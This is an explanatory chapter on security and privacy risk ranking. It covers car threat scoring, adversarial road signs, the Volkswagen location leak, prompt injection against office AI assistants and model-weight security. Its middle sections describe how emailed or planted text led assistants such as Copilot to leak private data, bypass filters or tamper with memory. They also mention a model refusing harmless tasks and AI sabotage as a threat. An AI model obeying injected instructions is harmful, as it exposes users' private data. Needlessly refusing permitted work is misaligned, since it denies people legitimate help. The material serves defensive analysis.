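A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several routes lead to the same result, the team can take the easiest. It then looks up the risk value, from 1 to 5, in a matrix like the standard's example:

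| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Finally, the team decides what to do about each risk. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists four options: avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with countermeasures, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. A team that accepts a risk because of an assumption must record its reasons. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more.

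The matrix gives a severe privacy harm the same score as a severe injury, but teams can lose sight of privacy when they combine the four ratings. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) uses the highest of the four as the overall impact, so the result, as with FIPS 200, does not show which kind of harm produced it. The worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) counts only safety. A carmaker can avoid both problems by calculating a separate risk value for each category of harm.

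### Two threats, six attackers

Suppose a carmaker assesses two threats. In the first, someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera misses it. The privacy impact is negligible, but the safety impact is severe if the car brakes for signs by itself, because missing one could kill someone. If the car only shows the driver an icon, a lower safety rating is reasonable. In the second threat, someone copies the customer location histories that the carmaker stores. The privacy impact is severe, and the safety impact is small unless a stalker gets the data.

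The points below are one plausible set of judgements. They appear in the order of the first table: time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment.

| Threat and assumed attacker | Points | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers: expert who needs five weeks to design a pattern for an unfamiliar camera system | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 28 | very low | 2 |
| Stickers: the same expert, who needs four weeks | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 15 | medium | 4 |
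| Stickers: teenager who prints a published pattern that works | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | high | 5 |
| Location data: expert outsider facing well-protected storage | 17 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 26 | very low | 2 |
| Location data: outsider who finds a password the company left exposed | 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4 | high | 5 |
| Location data: employee with access | 0 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6 | high | 5 |

The risk values for both threats range from one the carmaker would probably accept to the highest possible, although the harm is the same in every row. One extra week of work cuts the first value from 4 to 2, because the time score rises from 4 to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. Publication matters just as much, because the first attacker has to work out the method but later attackers can copy it. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks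 by the effort a copycat needs, unless tests show that each car requires new work.

The location ratings depend on whether the team trusts its own company's protection. Breier and Hou point out that a very low rating amounts to a claim that the defence is strong, whether or not anyone has checked. For hardware, they would give a defence no credit without evidence. A carmaker could sensibly apply the same rule to its cloud storage.

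The standard's two simpler methods miss these differences. One rates attacks only by how the attacker reaches the target, so every network attack is rated high and every attack that needs physical access is rated very low. The other uses a formula from a common scoring system for software flaws. Its highest possible score for a physical attack is 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou examined ten successful published hardware attacks on car components, and both methods would have rated all ten very low.

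Stickers on road signs fit these methods badly because the attacker touches the sign but never the car. Breier and Hou leave attacks that trick sensors out of their reference scores because these attacks need a separate interpretation. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine learning in automated driving and concluded that no single number can express an attacker's effort.

### Stop signs on a rooftop

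*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed adversarial signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving. Results from one car are weak evidence about others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States.

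The researchers chose three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera. For each attack, they designed stickers using two publicly available image-recognition models, hoping the stickers would also work on the cars' unknown systems. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which made 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine.

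Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks were transferred between models. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never fooled a car. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because their inventors had not released the code. The rebuilt versions worked 60.5–98.7% of the time on the models they were designed for, so errors in rebuilding them probably don't explain the failures.

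One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise it. If the car gets m chances and the sticker works with probability x each time, then:

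chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of making the car see a fake one = 1 − (1 − x)^m

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five tries, the attacker hides a real sign only 3% of the time but gets the car to accept a fake one 97% of the time. Using a more detailed version of this calculation, Wang and colleagues found that the success rate of one white-box attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another from 87.1% to 45.1%.

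Memory can't be the whole explanation, because both successful combinations hid a stop sign from a car that had the memory, while the one car without it resisted all six attacks. The formula also treats each chance as independent. In the tests, every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times, which suggests that a sticker that fools a camera once may keep fooling it. If so, the formula overestimates how hard it is to hide a sign.

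The 6.67% figure is the wrong one for a carmaker's assessment because it is an average across cars, and each manufacturer has to rate its own. Wang and colleagues told the maker of the vulnerable car about two attacks that had hidden the stop sign from it every time, so the company should rate the threat as highly feasible. The other three manufacturers have some evidence for a lower rating, but only from slow driving in good light.

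Threat models for cars should list fake signs as a separate threat from hidden signs. Wang and colleagues tested only hidden-sign attacks on real cars. In their calculations for academic models, a fake-sign attack succeeded 64.2% of the time even when designed on a different model. A fake stop sign beside a fast road could make a car brake in front of a lorry, and the memory that protects against hidden signs would make that more likely.

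### 800,000 parked cars

The second threat has already happened, at a much larger scale. In December 2024, Flüpke and Kreil of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, described how location data from the Volkswagen group's electric cars had been open to outsiders. Their slides, *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), list 807,357 affected cars. The coordinates were accurate to about 10 centimetres for 468,721 of them and to about 10 kilometres for the rest. The data included 893 million positions, or about 1,100 per car. Another set of records contained the names and email addresses of more than 600,000 users and, for some, phone numbers and home addresses.

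Cariad, the Volkswagen group's software company, had collected the data. Anyone who visited a certain web address could get a copy of a running program's memory, which contained login details for the cloud storage. According to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, an anonymous whistleblower found the data, and Cariad blamed a "misconfiguration" and responded within hours of being told. By the time of heise's report, the gap was closed and Cariad had seen no sign that anyone else had got in, although its analysis was not finished. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), a report from the news agency DPA, adds that the data had been online for months.

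Volkswagen told *Der Spiegel* that reaching the data took a very complex process with several stages, but this would hardly change the rating. Even an attack that took an expert a month would score 10 points, 4 for the time and 6 for the expertise, which still means high feasibility. With a severe privacy impact, the risk value is 5.

The company may have rated the impact too low as well. It said the leak had not affected sensitive information such as passwords or payment data. But people can't change their location history after a leak, as they can a password. Flüpke and Kreil could see from the positions where a person lived, worked and took their children to school, and who visited a brothel. A team that considered such data only moderately sensitive would get a risk value of 3 at most, and 1 if it also trusted the storage.

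### Choice or omission

Carmakers have good reasons to put safety before privacy when the two conflict. Allouah and colleagues argue that vehicle fleets give up privacy for robustness and speed, but they are discussing cars that exchange model updates in under a tenth of a second. Cariad said it collected its data to improve batteries and their software, and a delay in receiving those records would not have endangered lives.

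In *Comment on the VW data breach*, an opinion piece, Steevens argues that battery research did not need the coordinates, since charging data and distance travelled would have been enough, and that an app could find a parked car with a single signal that it soon deletes. The group's own practice supports him. Positions from Volkswagen and Seat cars were exact, while those from Audi and Škoda cars were accurate only to about 10 kilometres, apparently because somebody had decided that rough positions would do for those brands. Flüpke and Kreil list the failure to shorten the Volkswagen and Seat coordinates as one of three lapses, along with leaving the memory copy accessible and failing to disable a compromised password.

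All this suggests that privacy was overlooked. A reasoned decision to rank it lower would have brought some benefit in return, but the exact coordinates and the open web address did nothing for safety. Collecting so much data was more deliberate, and it is common among carmakers. Steevens notes that the Mozilla Foundation criticised 25 car brands for their data collection in 2023.

It is unclear from the slides and news reports whether Volkswagen had included this database in a threat analysis. It would have been easy to leave out, because engineers listing a car's assets naturally think of its brakes, keys and control units, and may not think of a battery-research archive at a software subsidiary. If they leave the archive off the list, the threats to it are never given a risk value.

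### Risks that add up across a fleet

The matrix also leaves out how many people an attack would hurt. The theft of one location history can get the same rating of 5 as the theft of half a million. If each exposed history does $100 of harm on average and a thief has a 1% chance of success in a year, the risk exposure is $1 for one car and about $469,000 for the 468,721 cars with exact positions.

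Location records from many cars reveal things that no single car's records do. A spy with one car's records can follow a person he already knows about, but with everyone's he can also start from a building and find out who parks there every morning. Flüpke and Kreil used this method to find people who worked at Germany's foreign intelligence service. In *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*, a written question to the European Commission in January 2025, Kosma Złotowski, a member of the European Parliament, raised the issue of one company holding so much data about drivers.

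Breier and Hou offer a partial remedy by asking whether a successful attack on one car also helps the attacker against others. In their example, every car of one type contains the same secret for access to its diagnostic functions, and a debug port, a connection that engineers use to test a chip, has been left open. Anyone who buys a used part can read out the secret for every car of that type. The simpler methods give this a risk value of 1 because the attacker needs physical access, while Breier and Hou's method gives it a 4. They would lock the port and then remove the shared secret, so that each car holds only a public key that is useless to a thief. Deleting or rounding coordinates similarly leaves less to steal, since a break-in can't expose data that the company doesn't have.

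Their method covers hardware, but carmakers also need a way to rate attacks on models. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) argue that ordinary risk assessments overlook such attacks, and that most tests of the attacks ignore whether anyone could carry them out in practice. Their tool ranks attacks by combining a questionnaire about the system with success rates from published experiments. Those rates could badly mislead a carmaker about road-sign attacks, because published experiments suggested a success rate nearly eight times what Wang and colleagues found on real cars. A carmaker would also have to test its own vehicles.

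Some defences create a conflict between safety and privacy. To guard against hidden stop signs, a carmaker could have its cars report every sign they see, build a shared map from the reports, and warn a car when its camera misses a sign on the map. This requires location data from the whole fleet. The map needs only the positions of the signs, however, so the carmaker could delete each car's identity as its report arrives and keep no record of where anyone drove.

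## Office assistants that read private files

Misleading inputs and data leaks can't be rated as separate threats for an office assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers questions such as "What did we promise this client?" by searching an employee's mail and documents, and strangers wrote some of that mail. A stranger whose text misleads the model may get it to reveal the employee's other mail and documents. A carmaker can rate an altered stop sign and a leaked location history separately, because someone who hides a sign from a camera learns nothing about the driver.

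Privacy depends on robustness when an assistant reads private files, whereas the two often conflicted in face recognition. Suppose the invented bank gives its loan officers such an assistant. Even with passwords, encryption and differential privacy, an applicant can still email a loan officer. The assistant has permission to open that email and every other customer's file, so the bank can't protect the files by ranking privacy first and leaving robustness for later.

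### Instructions and data in one stream

An attacker can carry out prompt injection by planting instructions in an email, a shared document or a web page and waiting for the assistant to open it, so he may never use the assistant himself. The person he harms is usually the user.

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a bank's website looks up a customer, a well-written program specifies in advance which part of the database request is the name. If someone registers under a name that looks like a database command, the database searches for that name instead of running the command.

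An office assistant may follow orders hidden in the emails it reads. Vassilev and colleagues trace this problem to language models combining the data channel and the instruction channel. The developer's rules, the employee's question and the emails the assistant has found all reach the model as one sequence of text, and it predicts what should come next. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore orders inside them. But this is learned behaviour, which fails some of the time.

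A filter also cannot simply delete every instruction from incoming mail, because a useful assistant has to notice requests such as "Please return the signed form by Friday." A sentence that is harmless when a person reads it can still cause harm when a model acts on it.

Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that does harm other than leaking data. It can stop an assistant from using its search tool, make it summarise a document wrongly, or make it send the same malicious email to everyone in the user's address book, so that the attack spreads like a worm. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. The result does not show how hard that prompt is to find, so training can still make attacks much harder.

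### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack on Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. They called it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chat history, as well as the company's internal sites. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot might later retrieve that email when answering the employee's ordinary question about work.

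The text of the email then led Copilot to put confidential details in its answer in a way that made the employee's own software send them to a server outside the company. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts, its rule that removed outside links from answers, and its list of approved sites from which the software could load content.

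The attack could reach any data Copilot was using at that moment, including the whole conversation so far, any documents it had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It could not copy all the company's files at once. But Copilot fetches the documents most relevant to a question, so an employee who asked about a planned merger would have put the merger papers within the attacker's reach.

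Nobody seems to have been harmed. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Microsoft had an interest in reporting no victims, but it was also best placed to check, because any stolen data would have passed through its servers. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in the flaw looking severe.

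Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025, about four months after the flaw was reported, and disclosed it publicly on 11 June, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Customers didn't have to do anything, and they could have done little before the repair, since Ravia knows of no setting that would have prevented the attack. An operator that buys such an assistant therefore relies on the supplier's work on robustness for part of its privacy.

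Ordinary access control did not help, because Copilot used the employee's own valid permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there.

### The same weakness in 2026

Researchers found similar flaws in several companies' products throughout 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a January case in which an outsider sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Google's Gemini assistant about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar entry. Under many companies' calendar settings, the outsider could read that entry. Gemini bypassed Google's calendar permissions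 even though they worked as designed.

Other attacks needed one click. In the same month, The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported an attack that started from a link to Microsoft's own website. It worked on the consumer version of Copilot but not on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version. In June, Underhill's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported another way to steal data with one click, this time from the office version. CoSnitch followed in August and tampered with the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

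The closest successor to EchoLeak is ReLeak, a set of three zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, disclosed them on 3 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each flaw let emailed instructions extract data in a different way. Microsoft had fixed one in September and two in November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

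Microsoft improved its defences between the two discoveries, as Cato's researchers acknowledge. But Copilot had also gained abilities, such as creating documents and running code, and the researchers used both of these to get data out. A supplier that fixes one such route at a time has to find each new one before an attacker does. Attackers can also search faster now, because they can have AI agents write and test malicious prompts, as Cato did to find ReLeak.

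### How well models resist

Developers have trained models to give less weight to instructions in outside text, and the best models now follow far fewer of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative test, a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models in 41 scenarios over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. An attack usually had to both make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

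Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so contestants weren't running out of attacks that worked. More capable models were only slightly more robust, so a company can't assume that choosing a more capable model will protect it.

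The contestants had advantages that real attackers lack, since they could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But real attackers don't have to stop after three weeks, and they can send emails almost for free. The bank could stop the self-employed applicant by limiting him to three loan applications a month, but it can't limit its mail that way without turning away customers.

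Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's published account of how it tested the model), all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have needed only eight attempts to reach 79%. Some targets must therefore have been much harder than others, so an average across them is a poor guide to any one assistant.

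Newer models do better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. But even a very low attack success rate is a problem in an office that receives a lot of email. Suppose the bank's staff receive 20,000 outside emails a day, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and the assistant reads them all. If 1.5% of injections work, the assistant follows an attacker's instructions about once every 33 days.

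### Planning for a model that gets fooled

Designers can assume that some prompt injections will succeed and limit what those injections can do. Vassilev and colleagues suggest this for any model that reads untrusted material, because current defences don't stop every known attack technique. For example, a designer can use several models with different permissions, or let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

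The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gave designers a simple way to recognise the danger. He calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and counted EchoLeak as one more case of it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

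- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. The third property is wider than Willison's because it also covers damage done without sending anything out, such as when an assistant deletes a customer's file at a stranger's request.

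Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The designer can prevent the theft in three ways, each with a different drawback for the user. The designer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

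None of the three gives complete protection. Trusted senders can pass on an attack without knowing it, as they would with the worm that Vassilev and colleagues describe. People also get used to clicking "approve", as Meta itself points out. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false statements in its answers.

EchoLeak shows that it can be hard to tell whether an assistant has the third property, the ability to take outward action. Copilot could not send emails by itself, according to Reddy and Gujral, but displaying its answer could make the employee's software contact another server. A designer who went through Meta's list might reasonably have missed this and decided that Copilot passed, because it read outside text and private files but took no outward action. To apply the rule properly, a designer has to count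 every connection that the surrounding software makes because of something the model wrote.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep all three properties by using separate language models to plan actions and to read untrusted text. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before every action.

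Suppose a loan officer asks the bank's assistant to send Ms Ortega the form that she requests in her latest email. The privileged model might write these steps:

1. Fetch the latest email from Ms Ortega.
2. Have the quarantined model name the form that she wants.
3. Fetch that form.
4. Send it to the address in her customer file.

If the email also contains an order to send the customer list to a stranger, the program won't carry it out, because it has no step for doing so and the model that could add one never reads the email. The email can still affect what the quarantined model reports in step 2, and might cause it to name another customer's file instead of a form. A security rule has to prevent this, for instance by blocking any document from being sent to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

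*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It divided AgentDojo's 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks among several agents under a coordinator. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this test, but the results were unfavorable to CaMeL. The last column of the table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded without CaMeL.

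| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended across agents | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

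With CaMeL in each agent, no model followed more than 0.5% of the attacks. GPT-5.5 completed 71 tasks instead of 84, while GPT-4.1 lost about half of its successes. The Fable 5 figures cover only 45 tasks. The model refused the other 52, which were harmless, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Its loss of 6.7 points is three tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less performance, but their other test, on industrial maintenance tasks, only partly supports this. In that test, with CaMeL in each agent, GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, but Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, a bigger drop than GPT-4.1's.

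Most of CaMeL's failures came from having to plan before reading. If Ms Ortega's email asks for a form and also mentions that she has moved house, an ordinary assistant can update her address, but CaMeL can do this only if its program already allowed for it. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so someone must document every tool first, which is a one-time job if the set of tools is fixed.

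When each agent had its own CaMeL, the few attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. One agent treated a web page or database entry as untrusted data but copied it into a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. In one demonstration, text planted in a database of job applicants caused the messaging agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. No attack then succeeded, but most models completed fewer of the benchmark's tasks.

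GPT-5.5 may still need protection despite the zero in the last column, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and well known, whereas a real attacker adapts. CaMeL's figures show only whether strangers could add steps to a plan, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the security rules, since any choice of rules would have been arbitrary. They also note that the interpreter can lose track of untrusted data when that data influences a value indirectly, by determining which of two branches the program takes.

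### Three assistants at the bank

The bank can apply Meta's rule to three assistants with access to different data. The first compares rival banks' published loan offers. The second uses manuals, minutes and internal mail to answer staff questions. The third helps loan officers handle clients' emails and files.

| Data | Outside text | Private data | Outward action | What the bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
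| Public | allowed | dropped | allowed, without staff logins | can't compare an offer with a particular client's loan |
| Internal | dropped | allowed | allowed within the bank | can't summarise suppliers' mail or check the web |
| Client records | allowed | allowed | a person approves each message and change | replies wait for staff, who must read each one |

The public-data assistant is the easiest to secure because it has no secrets to steal. A rival could still plant text on its own website that makes the assistant misquote a rate, so someone should check the figures before the bank advertises them.

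It is hard to decide which internal data counts as outside text. Minutes may quote a supplier's email, and the personnel folder is full of résumés, some of which contain text meant to fool AI. The bank should therefore sort documents by who wrote the words in them, not by folder. Meta describes a similar filter for a hypothetical coding agent, with people reviewing anything the filter blocks by mistake. A team that works mainly with suppliers' mail might instead let the assistant read everything but send nothing.

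The bank has the least choice with client records. The assistant's job is to answer clients' emails, and it can't do that without the files, so a person has to control what goes out. If the assistant drafts 400 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, staff will spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on approvals. They will probably stop reading the messages carefully, as Meta fears. The bank must also stop the software from loading outside content when it displays an answer, or data could leave without reaching the approval screen.

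The bank can reduce approvals by limiting the data the assistant can access. While it handles Ms Ortega's email, it could open only her file and reply only to the address already in that file. An injection in her email could then at most make the assistant send her own data back to her. Staff would need to approve only unusual steps, such as a message to a new address or a change to a loan. The drawback is that the assistant could not answer "Which other clients are in her position?" while it reads her mail. A loan officer could ask that in a separate session with no outside text and no memory carried over from the first, since CoSnitch worked partly through memory.

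Restricting access also changes whether CaMeL is worth using. The corrected version of Raff and colleagues' formula, which the bank used to compare its loan models, applies here too. With Fable 5, CaMeL lowers the share of tasks completed by 6.7 percentage points and cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 1.5% to zero. If one task in a thousand involves an injection, CaMeL is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than about 4,460 times as much as a failed task. If a failed task costs $5 in staff time, that threshold is about $22,000. It falls to about $1,700 if attackers who adapt to the bank's assistant succeed 20% of the time.

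If an assistant can search all 40,000 customer files, a successful injection could easily cost the bank more than either figure, because even the higher one is only 56 cents per file. If the assistant can open only the file of the client who wrote, and can send it only to that client, a successful injection costs the bank very little. The bank can then use the ordinary assistant and keep the tasks it would lose with CaMeL.

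## Developers of the most capable models

The model inside the bank's office assistant belongs to another company. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to rank security, privacy and robustness for themselves, and they worry about greater harm than the bank does. A thief can use the bank's loan model to cheat the bank, but might use a leading model, with its safeguards removed, to get help with a biological weapon or with hacking into thousands of companies.

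Some of the developers' own customers are attackers too. To catch them, a developer wants to keep conversations that honest customers want deleted.

### Five levels of thief

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's filters and bans no longer apply. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), sets out five security levels, each corresponding to the strongest attacker that the defences should stop.

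| Level | Attacker | Most that the attacker would put into one theft |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | professional criminals looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
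| SL5 | the same agencies on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND starts from the attacker's capabilities and works out which defences would be enough, whereas carmakers start from an attack and score how hard it would be. RAND's approach makes it easier for a company to say which attackers it does not expect to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and says the report estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

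Even the top level, SL5, is not a guarantee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write down the requirements, defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach it and expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources. If so, the right-hand column will go out of date, because a theft that took 100 people in 2024 may soon take ten people and many AI agents.

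Some developers may have simpler problems to fix. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers still sometimes keep weights on their own machines, including laptops. Knowledge of how to build a model is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to this knowledge, which an employee can give away in a short conversation.

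### Who the frameworks leave out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, has the clearest public list of excluded attackers. Its "ASL-3 Security Standard" applied to models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods.

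Anthropic's security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders and those working for a state. The policy counts employees as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covered only employees who would have to break into those systems first. That seems to put it somewhat below SL3 on RAND's scale, which includes protection against insiders.

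Anthropic added the footnote on 14 May 2025. Before then, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days after the change, Anthropic activated the standard for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4.

In the list of past changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from many people using a model without safeguards. It considered a jailbreak that works on every question more likely to lead to such use than theft of the model's weights, which few employees were in a position to steal. For models that automate AI research, it argued that the main threat was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

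This argument about risk exposure depends on what a thief does with the copy. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone finds such a jailbreak and a 0.5% chance that an insider steals the weights. The jailbreak is 20 times as likely, but Anthropic can repair it, perhaps within a month, and cannot recall a file posted online. If harm is proportional to the time that people can use the unguarded model, the expected harm from theft equals that from the jailbreak once the copy has been useful for 20 months. The exclusion makes sense if insiders are very unlikely to steal the weights, or if a thief would keep the copy private.

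Leaving some attackers out of its standard gave Anthropic's researchers some freedom, because the staff who train and run a model have to work with its weights, and every extra check slows that work. It also let Anthropic avoid a promise that it might not have been able to keep. A company can still defend against attackers that its standard leaves out. Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 included temporary access to weights, approval by a second person, and fake weights to lure thieves.

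For states, the reasoning was that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That is plausible for biological weapons, since a large state can employ its own specialists. It is less plausible for hacking, which the 2025 policy listed only as a capability to keep under review. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra reports that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A copy of such a model would clearly be useful to a spy agency.

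### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version required at least the next standard up, ASL-4, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and described that standard as protection against theft by states. Version 3.4, in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed for new biological weapons and for models that automate research. They also include controls on insiders with the highest access, including the company's chief executive.

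Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to pursue "moonshot" security research, which it says it has begun. It also plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because careful companies would fall behind and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

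This argument has some force for model weights, because a thief who wants a capable model needs to steal only one. If a rival with an equally good model stays at SL3, a company that pays for SL4 has done little to keep the capability from a state. But the argument fails for a developer that is clearly ahead, since nobody else has an equivalent model to steal. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own.

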